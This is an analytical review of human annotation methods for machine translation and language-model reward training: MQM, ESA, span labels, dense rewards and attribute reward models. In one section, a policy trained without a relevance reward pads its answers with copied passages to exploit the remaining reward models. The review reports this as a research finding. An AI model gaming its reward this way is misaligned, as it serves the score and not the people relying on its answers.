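From 2008 to 2016, judges at WMT, a yearly evaluation campaign for translation systems, ranked competing translations. After that, they scored each translation from 0 to 100. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested a more detailed method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment of text and labeled each with a category and severity. Most minor errors counted for 1 point and most major errors for 5, while a segment too garbled to analyze counted for 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart, so the weight does not measure how much a major error harms a reader.

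For comparison, other professionals gave each segment an overall rating from 0 to 6. With the error scores grouped into seven bands, agreement between pairs of translators was 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, compared with 0.30 and 0.17 for the overall ratings. The grouping probably raises agreement on the error scores, since every score above 0 and up to 5 falls into the same band. Error marking also cost three times as much as overall rating.

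*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes ESA, a protocol meant to be cheaper than MQM. Annotators mark each error as minor or major without naming its category, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. On English–German translations, the typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Two groups using ESA also agreed better on segment scores than two groups using MQM, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.28. This comparison somewhat disadvantages MQM, because one of the MQM groups had worked in an earlier study with different software. When the same annotators repeated the task two months later, their ESA scores were more consistent than their MQM scores on one measure of correlation (0.40 against 0.19) and less consistent on another (0.15 against 0.21).

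Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of formats in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. They had the same three professionals judge each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking anything. They turned the error marks into scores and the scores into verdicts of better, worse or equal, so that all three formats could be compared directly. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

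| Format | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Errors marked, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | about 1.2 |
| Better translation chosen, no marks | 0.24 | 0.24 | about 0.4 |

All these figures are low, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Marking errors alone was no more reliable than making a plain choice. Combining marking with comparison was more reliable, but substantially so only for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that a plain choice forces annotators to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest on the shortest segments. If the same holds for chatbot answers, which are usually much longer than these segments, comparisons of long answers will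 be even less reliable.

### Whether disagreement over spans is noise

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the disagreement among their annotators reflects the breadth of people's preferences rather than noise. They had not asked annotators to mark every good or bad passage, so an annotator might well agree with someone else's mark without having made it. The spans were also long, averaging about 80 words, so annotators could easily draw different boundaries around the same complaint.

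Low agreement is consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it. Suppose an answer has ten faulty sentences, and two annotators who would object to all ten each mark only five, chosen at random. They will make the same decision on about five sentences, the number expected by chance, so their kappa will be about zero. Two annotators who tossed a coin for each sentence without reading the answer would also score about zero. Showing annotators each other's marks and asking whether they agree could distinguish these cases, but CH-Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

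Translation studies offer partial evidence on whether annotators disagree because of stable differences in taste. If they did, each annotator would mark the same errors on a second reading. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work after two months, the new marks overlapped the old ones in only 29 percent of cases, even though a single shared character counted as an overlap. The figure was 12 percent when severity and category also had to match.

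Song and colleagues measured a related inconsistency. Different systems often make the same error when translating the same sentence, and an annotator should mark it in both translations. Annotators marked such errors consistently in only 27 percent of cases when they saw one Chinese–English translation at a time, compared with 67.5 percent when they saw the two translations together. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from showing the translations separately, and is hard to attribute to differences in taste.

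People also miss obvious errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Annotators using MQM marked the damaged passage 76 percent of the time, and those using ESA 56 percent. An unmarked passage is therefore weak evidence that the annotator approved of it.

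Omissions probably don't explain all of the disagreement between annotators. The official WMT annotators marked about seven times as many errors as Kocmi and colleagues' MQM annotators did in the same translations, but their marks overlapped with only half of the errors that Kocmi and colleagues' annotators marked. (Another table in the paper puts this coverage at 89 percent, but it counts every segment without marks as fully covered.) If the WMT annotators had only been more thorough, they would have marked nearly all of these errors, so some of the other half are probably mistakes or matters of opinion.

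CH-Wang and colleagues are therefore partly right. Annotators do leave out faults they would recognize, but which ones they leave out varies from day to day, so the omissions are ordinary noise. The harm depends on how researchers use the labels. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite only the passages that annotators disliked, so a missed fault means they lose one chance to improve an answer. Wu and colleagues treated unmarked sub-sentences as free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, so a missed fault becomes a wrong label. They also discarded marks for these faults that were shorter than five words, because most contained little information or came from very strict workers.

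### Time and cost

In Wu and colleagues' study, detailed feedback and pairwise comparisons each took about 6 minutes per question and cost about $1.65. For detailed feedback, a worker marked the errors in one answer, pointed out what was missing and wrote a corrected version. For comparisons, a worker judged four answers in all six possible pairs. The comparisons covered four times as many answers, but the detailed feedback also produced a written correction. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

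In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, the full protocol took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9 percent more than the 419 seconds for a comparison alone. On average, annotators highlighted about ten spans and ticked about forty reasons per pair. That is too much to do in the extra 36 seconds, so they must have done most of the marking in time they would otherwise have spent reading and deciding. CH-Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, which is that choosing between two long answers already requires people to work out what is wrong with each.

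They also calculate that their protocol is more than nine times faster per training pair, because each comparison comes with about nine further pairs, one for each disliked span. But no person judged those further pairs. A language model rewrote each disliked span, and the researchers assumed the rewrite was better. They caution against simply counting pairs.

Song and colleagues' translators took about three times as long to mark errors side by side as to choose the better translation. One likely reason this differs from CH-Wang and colleagues' result is that the translated segments averaged only 32 to 72 English words, which left little reading time during which the translators could also mark errors. They also had to assign each error a category and a severity from a fixed scheme.

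At that price, a project could buy three plain choices from different people for every pair of translations with marked errors. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of n judgments from the reliability r of one:

n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

If we treat Song and colleagues' alpha of 0.24 as the reliability of a single plain choice, the average of three has a reliability of 0.49, higher than the 0.25 and 0.36 for a single side-by-side error annotation. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that someone who only wants to know which of two short texts is better should collect more plain choices. Error marks are worth the extra time when the training method uses the location or category of each error. For long answers, this comparison would change if marking errors adds only 9 percent to the time.

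### What overall judgments miss

More judgments would not remove a bias that the annotators share, and Freitag and colleagues found such a bias in WMT's 2020 results. For Chinese–English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation last of nine entries. Professional translators who marked errors ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation. Part of the reason may be that the crowd workers compared entries with another English translation instead of the Chinese original, so correct but different wording could look like a mistake.

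For English–German, one entry was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as possible. It came last of ten in the official ranking but third, ahead of every machine translation, in the ranking based on marked errors. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate.

However, these biases do not show that overall ratings are worse than error marks, because the raters also differed in expertise. Freitag and colleagues separated the two factors by having crowd workers and professionals use the same 0-to-6 scale. The professionals' overall ratings put every human translation above every machine translation in both languages, as the error marks did, but the crowd workers' ratings did not. So for ranking whole systems, the raters' expertise mattered more than whether they marked errors. On individual segments, which are closer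 to what a reward model learns from, the professionals' overall ratings and the error scores correlated at only about 0.5.

Annotators who compare chatbot answers on subjects they do not know are in a similar position to the crowd workers. They can more easily judge whether an answer reads well than whether it is correct. Asking them to mark false sentences would not give them the missing knowledge, though it might prompt them to look for it. Wu and colleagues gave their annotators passages for checking each claim, which may have contributed as much to the 92 percent agreement on factual errors as the sentence-level format did.

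Overall scores also capture information that error marks omit. When Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with the official WMT error annotations, the scores that annotators gave after marking errors agreed with the official annotations better than scores calculated from the marks alone. For single segments, the annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.23 in one group and 0.25 in another, compared with 0.17 and 0.24 for the calculated scores. In the test with random words, ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86 percent of the time but marked the damage only 56 percent of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable, because chance alone would lower the score in up to half of the cases, but some annotators evidently noticed a problem without highlighting it.

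Asking for both also makes fixed weights unnecessary. WMT adopted this combination for its 2024 campaign. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that professional translators applied ESA to nearly 50,000 translations in that campaign.

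## Experiments in which the same annotators gave both span labels and preferences

Span labels are worth collecting only if they lead to a better policy than comparisons from the same people would. Two experiments tested this. Wu and colleagues had one group of workers mark errors and, as a separate task, compare answers, then trained a policy on each kind of feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues had each annotator do both tasks on the same pair of answers. Both teams report that span labels led to better policies. But the policies they compared also differed in other ways, and researchers have since obtained some of the same benefits from ordinary preferences.

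### A reward for each segment and category

Wu and colleagues give the policy the following reward at token t:

r_t = Σ_k w_k · R_k(segment ending at t) − β · log[P(token t) / P_start(token t)]

The sum runs over the error categories, and w_k is the weight of category k. A category contributes only at the last token of each of its segments, which are sentences in the case of factual accuracy. The last term is the drift penalty, which here applies at every token, and β sets its strength. P and P_start are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to the token.

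In the question-answering experiment, β was 0.3. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the starting model did, the penalty for that token is 0.3 × log 2 ≈ 0.21. The penalty for four such tokens is slightly larger than the 0.8 reward for a simple sentence that is both relevant and true.

### Toxic language: the same score, paid more often

Wu and colleagues first tested the effect of reward density alone. They had GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019, continue openings from web texts that tend to elicit toxic language. Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, supplied the reward, so they didn't have to collect new labels. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. Another received the change in this score after each sentence. The intermediate scores cancel when these changes are added, so both policies were maximizing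 essentially the same total.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled four continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. This score averaged 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 after training with one final reward, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The model trained with sentence rewards wrote more fluent text than the one trained with a final reward, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a larger language model assigns the text higher probability. Perplexity was 9.77 with sentence rewards, 11.75 with one final reward, and 9.58 for the untrained model.

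The two runs used different drift penalties, however. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both and chose those that gave similar perplexity: a β of 0.1 for sentence rewards and 0.3 for the single reward. They found that a weaker penalty lowers toxicity and raises perplexity, so the weaker penalty may explain some of the difference in toxicity. But the sentence-reward policy had lower perplexity despite its weaker penalty, which suggests that denser rewards improved the trade-off between toxicity and perplexity.

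Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test score. The experiment therefore shows that the policy optimized Perspective's score more efficiently, but not whether people would find its text less toxic.

### Question answering: three reward models against one

The question-answering experiment used human labels. It asked ambiguous factual questions, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two people held the office. The policy received Wikipedia passages containing the relevant information, so the task tested whether it could use a source faithfully rather than recall facts.

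Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then judged the model's answers to the other 2,853 training questions and to 500 development questions. Their comparisons produced 14,981 preference pairs without ties.

All the reward models started from the same small text encoder, Longformer-base. The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input, with a separator before each sub-sentence, and predicts at each separator whether the next sub-sentence contains an error. The factuality model does the same for sentences, but its input also includes the passages.

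The completeness model learns from pairs of answers, using the same loss as an ordinary reward model, but no worker compared those answers. Wu and colleagues matched the sub-sentences of each worker's corrected answer to the most similar sentences in the passages, and used the matched sentences to represent what a complete answer should cover. They then sampled four answers from the policy and treated the ones that covered this material better as more complete. This gave 6,821 pairs.

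For the final test, the same workers compared the trained policies on 200 new questions. The policy trained on error marks won 61 comparisons (30.5 percent), the one trained on preferences won 49 (24.5 percent), and the other 90 (45 percent) were ties. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly 30 percent of the time.

The result for completeness was clearer, with the policy trained on error marks winning 39 comparisons, losing 19 and tying 142. Workers also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in its answers than in those of the preference-trained policy. Compared with the starting model, preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made answers less relevant.

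A policy trained to avoid three kinds of error would be expected to make fewer of them than a policy trained for overall quality. The overall verdict is the fairer test because the preference-trained policy was trained for overall quality. On that test, error marks did about as well as preferences, and perhaps somewhat better.

### Why the accuracy figures are not comparable

Wu and colleagues also report each reward model's accuracy on the development questions. The last column shows the accuracy expected from guessing, or from always answering "no error" if errors were as common as in the training data.

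| Reward model | What it predicts | Accuracy | Without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | which of two answers a worker preferred | 57.2% | 50% |
| Completeness | which of two answers covers more of the needed material | 70.9% | 50% |
| Factuality | whether a sentence has a factual error | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Relevance | whether a sub-sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 69.6% | about 52% |

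The factuality model has the highest accuracy, but it is only about 10 points better than a model that never reports an error. The relevance model is about 17 points better than the same strategy. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes and found that all of them concerned background information, whose relevance is debatable.

Even the two models that compare answers have different tasks. The completeness labels came from a consistent rule based on text overlap, which a model can learn more easily than a person's weighing of every fault in two answers. Wu and colleagues take the 57.2 percent as evidence that overall comparisons are more ambiguous than judgments about one kind of error. That is plausible, but the figure could also be low because the model is small and was trained on answers to fewer than 3,000 questions.

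Wu and colleagues do not report how often the total of the three category scores, combined with the chosen weights, picks the answer that workers preferred. Without this direct test, their figures show that each category is easier to predict than a preference, but not that the combination is a better guide to what people want.

The low accuracy also means that error marks were compared with a weak baseline. A preference-trained reward model that is right only 57 percent of the time gives the policy a poor training signal, and better preference data might have closed or reversed the gap.

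### How the categories restrain one another

Wu and colleagues then retrained the policy three times, leaving out a different reward model each time. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments that the corresponding reward model classified as error-free. Completeness is an average score with no natural scale.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
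|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three reward models | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy padded its answers with long stretches copied from the passages, as one would expect when every true sentence earns a reward. When asked how much it cost to raise the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it described the accident and the salvage, then gave the total cost of the disaster twice.

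Without the factuality model, answers became short and direct, and often wrong. One answer put the cost of raising the ship at about $2 billion, but the source's figure also includes compensation to victims, towing and scrapping. Answers remained mostly accurate without the completeness model but left out useful background.

Each reward model alone can therefore give bad answers high scores, but the others limit how far the policy can exploit this. Separate scores have an advantage over a single score because developers can see which quality is falling and adjust its weight. But the reward models cover only the three categories that the researchers chose, so they would not stop the policy from producing answers with a fault that none of them penalizes.

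The balance also depends heavily on the weights. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.2 raised the average length from 75 to 99 and then to 110. The share of sentences judged factually correct rose from 0.760 to 0.816 and then to 0.860, while relevance fell from 0.637 to 0.513 and then to 0.425. Wu and colleagues searched over weights and chose 0.3 because all three rewards rose during training with it. They did not derive the weights from people's overall preferences, and someone with a different task would have to repeat the search.

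Finally, the policy trained on error marks differed from the one trained on preferences in several ways. Its training used three reward models instead of one, gave rewards partway through the answer, separated errors by category, and had separately tuned settings. Wu and colleagues did not test a policy that received the three category scores only at the end, or one that received a single overall quality score after each sentence, so their results don't show how much location and category each contributed.

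### From disliked spans to preference pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues turned the span labels into new preference pairs instead of using them as rewards. This lets developers keep the usual training methods and avoid choosing weights.

They began with reviews of restaurants and other businesses, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about each document, and Llama 3.1 8B answered them. On average, annotators marked 4.7 disliked spans per answer but only 0.5 liked ones.

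Next, the researchers gave the same Llama model its answer, the document and all of the annotator's feedback, and asked it to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each step produced a complete new version of the answer. The model could change text around the span where necessary. The researchers included the liked spans in the feedback but did not instruct the model to rewrite them. They automatically checked how much the text had changed, and rejected any chain of versions in which a step made several separate edits.

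For an answer with three disliked spans, the chain has four versions: the original a⁰, then a¹, a² and the final rewrite a³. It can supply training pairs in several ways:

- **First edit:** a¹ is better than a⁰.
- **Full rewrite:** a³ is better than a⁰.
- **Stepwise edits:** a¹ is better than a⁰, a² is better than a¹, and a³ is better than a².

The 277 annotated answers yielded 277 chains with 1,303 steps in total. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the policy on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, which raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. So their experiment tests whether span labels produce better training pairs, and only indirectly whether they would produce a better reward model.

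### What the Elo scores show

Four people compared answers from the resulting policies, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, which are chess ratings that use the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. A language model also judged more comparisons on more prompts. The intervals in the table are for each policy's difference from the one trained on all the stepwise edits.

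| Training data | Pairs | Elo, people | 95% interval for difference | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Imitation of final rewrites only | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preferences | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, a sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
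| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The lead of 169 points over ordinary preferences means that people would choose the stepwise policy's answer about 73 percent of the time. The interval is wide, about 51 to 81 percent, because people made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, or about 12 or 13 for each of the 21 possible pairings of the seven policies. The model judge made 2,898 comparisons, which give a lead of 253 points with a much narrower interval. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the judge may prefer the same kinds of answers as the rewriting model.

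The evidence that single edits are better than full rewrites is much weaker. The difference is 22 points in human judgments and 12 in the model judge's, but both intervals include zero. Training on all 1,303 steps was also little better than training on a sample of 277. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having an improved answer to compare with the original, rather than from isolating each fault.

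First edits did worse than the equally large sample of steps from anywhere in the chain, by 95 points according to people and 167 according to the model judge. Both sets contain small edits, so edit size alone cannot explain the difference. It may be because first edits address only the earliest disliked span, whereas the sample covers faults throughout the answers. The sample also includes later versions, in which some faults have already been fixed.

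### What the comparison leaves out

The policies trained on edits had an advantage over the one trained on ordinary preferences because CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them to imitate the final rewrites before preference training. They skipped this step for the ordinary-preference policy, since a project that collects only comparisons would have no rewrites to imitate. That is reasonable for comparing complete procedures, but it makes the value of the pairs themselves harder to judge.

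Imitation alone did not help. The policy trained only by imitation scored 1377, compared with 1383 for the starting model, so the missing imitation step is unlikely to explain the whole lead. It could still have made the later training more effective. The simplest check would be to train on ordinary preferences after the same imitation step.

The experiment also lacks a version in which the Llama model revises its answers without human feedback. A model that rereads its answer alongside the document might fix many faults on its own, and training on those revisions might give some of the same improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues note that the model could supply the span feedback itself, but they had not tried it. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the annotators' marks and how much from the rewriting.

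The method also depends on the training loss. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses for each kind of pair and kept the one that worked best on separate validation data. With stepwise edits, standard DPO could badly degrade the policy's output, a known risk when two answers are nearly identical. They also note that an intermediate version may be worse than the one before it, for example when only half of the answer has been changed to a new style.

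### Spreading an ordinary reward over the answer

Since span labels allow denser rewards, some of their benefit might come from density alone. Researchers can test this by taking a reward model trained on ordinary preferences and dividing its score among the parts of an answer. Any improvement then cannot come from additional human feedback.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's score for an answer among its tokens according to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the representation used to calculate the score. If a token has 3 percent of the attention and the answer scores 4, the token receives 0.12. The shares add up to the original score, so the best policy stays the same.

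As a control, they divided the score equally among all tokens, which makes the reward dense without indicating which tokens matter. The table shows the average reward during training, so it reflects both how fast a policy improved and how good it became.

| Task | One final reward | Divided equally | Divided by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
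| Helpful dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, dividing the reward equally produced about 86 percent of the improvement that dividing it according to attention did. For film reviews, equal division was worse overall than a single reward, although it was more stable when the researchers required longer reviews. For summaries, the differences were within the margin of error. A denser reward can therefore help substantially on its own, but not in every task.

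In a separate comparison of the dialogue policies, a language-model judge preferred the attention-based policy to the single-reward policy 69 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues do not report this figure for the policy trained with the reward divided equally, so the result does not show that using attention to place the reward improved the answers.

Attention weights are also a poor substitute for labels that mark errors. They are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If an answer scores well overall, a false sentence in it that gets a lot of attention receives a large positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance and uses Shapley values instead. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added to different combinations of the other segments. This value can be negative, so a false sentence can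 lose reward if the reward model detects the falsehood.

These results bear on Wu and colleagues' question-answering test, in which the preference-trained policy received its whole reward at the end of each answer. Dividing that reward among the sentences might have improved the policy without more annotation. The measured effect of span labels therefore includes any benefit of more frequent rewards alone.

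### A reward model that learns to score sentences

A reward model can also learn sentence scores from whole-answer preferences. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) score the answer up to the end of each sentence and take the change in score as that sentence's reward. A weighted sum of these rewards gives the score of the whole answer, and they train the model on the preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss.

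The weights are essential because with equal weights the changes telescope and the model is equivalent to an ordinary one. If the changes are +3, +3 and −2 and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the total is 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the fault in the last sentence counts for more than it would with equal weights. The model learns to set the weights for each answer.

On RewardBench, this model was on average 2.7 percent more accurate than a whole-answer model trained on the same data, and 7.1 percent more accurate on reasoning. The training labels did not include the location of any fault, so the improvement came from the model's structure.

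Qiu and colleagues then used both reward models to train policies, giving the reward either once at the end or after each sentence. This separates the effect of the reward model's quality from the effect of how often the reward is given. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which a language-model judge preferred the trained policy to the policy before training, adjusted for answer length because judges tend to favor longer answers.

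| Reward model | 3B policy, one reward | 3B policy, per sentence | 8B policy, one reward | 8B policy, per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer | 56.0 | 57.9 | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| Sentence-level | 60.3 | 60.3 | 63.4 | 71.5 |

For the larger policy, density added 5 points with the whole-answer model and 8 with the sentence-level model. For the smaller policy, density added 2 points with the whole-answer model and none with the sentence-level model, while the better reward model added 2 to 4. Both factors can therefore matter, and the value of density depends on the policy. The results cover two policies and one training algorithm, and a difference of a point or two may be noise.

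Scoring smaller parts of an answer does not always give better results. A reward model that scored individual tokens led the smaller policy to write answers more than four times as long as the whole-answer model did, without a higher length-adjusted score. Using the whole-answer model to score sentences cut the smaller policy's answers to less than half their length and lowered its unadjusted win rate from 72 to 55 percent. Qiu and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward model does not score sentences accurately.

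### How much location a preference can reveal

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) supports that conclusion. Nikulkov tested whether reward models could predict which of two answers people preferred from only the first half of each. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model was right 51 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 93 percent when it was given the complete answers. Normal training uses only the score at the last token, so nothing makes the earlier scores meaningful.

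His remedy adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss, one for differences between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for jumps between the scores of neighboring tokens. The first penalty is a squared error, so it is lowest when an intermediate score equals the average final score of answers with the same opening. If half of those answers score 2 and half score 6, the best score for the opening is 4. Each intermediate score therefore predicts the final one, and a sudden fall suggests that something went wrong at that point.

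With these penalties, the Llama model's accuracy rose to 85 percent on half-answers and stayed at 93 percent on complete answers. Ordinary training had therefore failed to use information in the preferences about the parts of an answer.

However, better intermediate scores did not produce a better policy. Nikulkov used his reward model in PPO, which already trains a value model to predict future reward. The policy still received its reward at the end, but the new reward model also provided the starting point for these predictions. A language-model judge preferred the resulting policy in 33.7 percent of cases and the ordinary one in 34.3 percent. In another version, which used the reward model's predictions without further training, memory use fell by 27 percent and the time per training step by 19 percent. This suggests that when the algorithm already learns to assign credit, denser feedback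 helps partly by reducing the memory and time needed for training. These experiments did not test giving a reward for each sentence.

Nikulkov also measured how well such models locate mistakes, using ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The test's F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

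| Training or method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences, with Nikulkov's penalties | 23.7 |
| Correctness of final answers, with Nikulkov's penalties | 44.9 |
| The same model, with credit divided by attention | 24.7 |
| Step labels, two Llama 3.1 8B models | 26.6 and 28.4 |
| Step labels, Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters | 73.5 and 78.3 |

The model learned little from ordinary preferences about where mathematical errors occur. Attention did poorly even for the model whose intermediate scores achieved 44.9, so the improvements Chan and colleagues found probably do not depend on locating errors precisely.

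The best models by far were trained on labeled steps, which suggests that such labels can provide information that is hard to recover from outcomes. But these were Qwen models built for mathematics, and the two step-trained models built on the same Llama model as Nikulkov's did worse than his. Training on step labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can find errors, and the quality of the labels and the choice of base model may matter as much as how detailed the labels are.

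## Accuracy tests of reward models built from separate attributes

Wu and colleagues did not test whether their weighted category scores agreed with people's overall preferences. Researchers have since run similar tests on reward models that score attributes such as correctness or clarity, and scoring attributes separately has not reliably made the final score more accurate. It seems to help when the attributes cover what people care about and the model gives more weight to those that matter for a given prompt, but several of the reported gains may have other causes.

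### From attribute scores to a reward

A two-stage attribute model first predicts a score for each of M attributes, then combines them into one reward:

s₁, …, s_M = f(prompt, answer)

reward = g(s₁, …, s_M)

The predictor f is usually a language model with M numerical outputs, trained on people's ratings of each attribute. The rule g is often a weighted sum, whose weights a developer can set by hand or fit to overall ratings or preferences. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, point out that this is the structure of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a few named concepts from the input and then computes its output from those concepts alone.

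Like Wu and colleagues' categories, the attribute bottleneck lets developers see why an answer scored well, and each attribute may be easier to learn than an overall preference. But attribute scores contain only information already in the prompt and the answer, so with enough preference data, a model that learns preferences directly could do just as well without losing what the attributes leave out.

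The Moon example shows how the ranking can go wrong. The annotator preferred Answer B, which scored 4 for correctness and 3 for coherence, to Answer A, which scored 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × correctness + 0.4 × coherence | 2.8 | 3.6 | B |
| 0.3 × correctness + 0.7 × coherence | 3.4 | 3.3 | A |
| Coherence only | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |
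| The 0.6 and 0.4 rule, but the predictor misses A's false sentence and rates its correctness 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | A |

With these two attributes and weights that add up to 1, B wins only if correctness has a weight above one third. If correctness is missing, no positive weight on coherence gives the right order. In the last row, the attributes and weights are right, but the order is still wrong because the predictor is wrong about one attribute.

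### Image ratings: the direct model wins

Collins and colleagues ran the most direct test, using about 5,000 images that AI models had generated from more than 1,300 written prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 by how satisfied they were with it for a particular use, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide. The researchers averaged the nine ratings and divided the images into good and bad. They used half of the prompts for training.

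The comparison model learned this overall verdict directly. The two-stage models first learned up to twelve attributes, then learned a linear rule for predicting the same verdict from them. Eight attributes covered whether the image was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. The other four covered whether the image matched the objects, descriptions, actions and relations in the prompt.

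The labels for these attributes came from software, not people. PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, labeled the eight image qualities. A program called VQ² measured how well the image matched the prompt by turning the prompt into questions, such as what color the backpack is, and estimating how likely the image was to show the expected answers.

Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one. The direct model did better than the two-stage models trained on the same number of images. Its advantage was greater at equal cost, because the researchers assumed that each attribute label costs as much as an overall rating. Labeling twelve attributes of one image would then cost as much as giving twelve images an overall rating.

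The assumption that judging eight attributes takes eight times as long as making one overall choice probably overstates the time needed. When people later compared pairs of images, an overall choice took 53 seconds on average. Judging which image was more distorted took 56 seconds, but the other seven image qualities took only 13 to 24 seconds each. All eight together took about 3.5 times as long as the overall choice. This does not affect the result at equal amounts of data.

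The direct model's advantage did not carry over to new images. Collins and colleagues had both reward models score newly generated images and selected 194 pairs on which the models strongly disagreed. Three people judged each pair. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6 percent of the time and the two-stage model's 24.9 percent, and were unsure in the remaining 49.5 percent. Some attributes were also nearly useless for telling these images apart. People were unsure which image was funnier 98.6 percent of the time.

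The experiment is good evidence that more labels per example do not always produce a better reward model. It is weaker evidence about attribute ratings from people, because PaLI's answers may be a poor substitute for them. The direct model could also adjust its whole network to people's ratings, while the networks in the two-stage models learned only from machine labels, and people's ratings determined only the dozen or so weights in the final rule. The experiment did not test pairwise preferences, because the direct model learned from ratings of single images. An average of nine ratings is probably also much more reliable than the single comparison that chat datasets often provide.

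### A synthetic target with known attributes

Collins and colleagues suspected they might have chosen the wrong attributes. In a second experiment, they replaced people's ratings with verdicts that a decision tree calculated from PaLI's labels. The tree checked whether the image was photorealistic, then whether it was visually compelling, then whether it was chaotic.

A two-stage model trained on these three attributes predicted the verdict better than a model trained on the verdict alone. Adding the other image attributes made little difference. When the model had only attributes that the tree did not use, its accuracy fell sharply, even though it relied on related ones, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling".

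This shows that attribute labels can make learning more efficient when the attributes fully determine the verdict. But the researchers knew the relevant attributes, the labels could not disagree with the verdict because they defined it, and there was no human inconsistency. Since the experiment removed all these difficulties at once, it does not establish whether the two-stage models failed on human ratings because the attributes were wrong or because PaLI labeled them badly. It also does not show that people's preferences break down into a few attributes in this way.

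### What the HelpSteer ratings add

The HelpSteer datasets contain human ratings of answers on separate attributes. *HelpSteer* defines correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, coherence as consistent and clear expression, complexity as the expertise needed to write the answer, and verbosity as the amount of detail. In a linear regression, these four ratings explained 73.0 percent of the variation in helpfulness across 37,120 answers.

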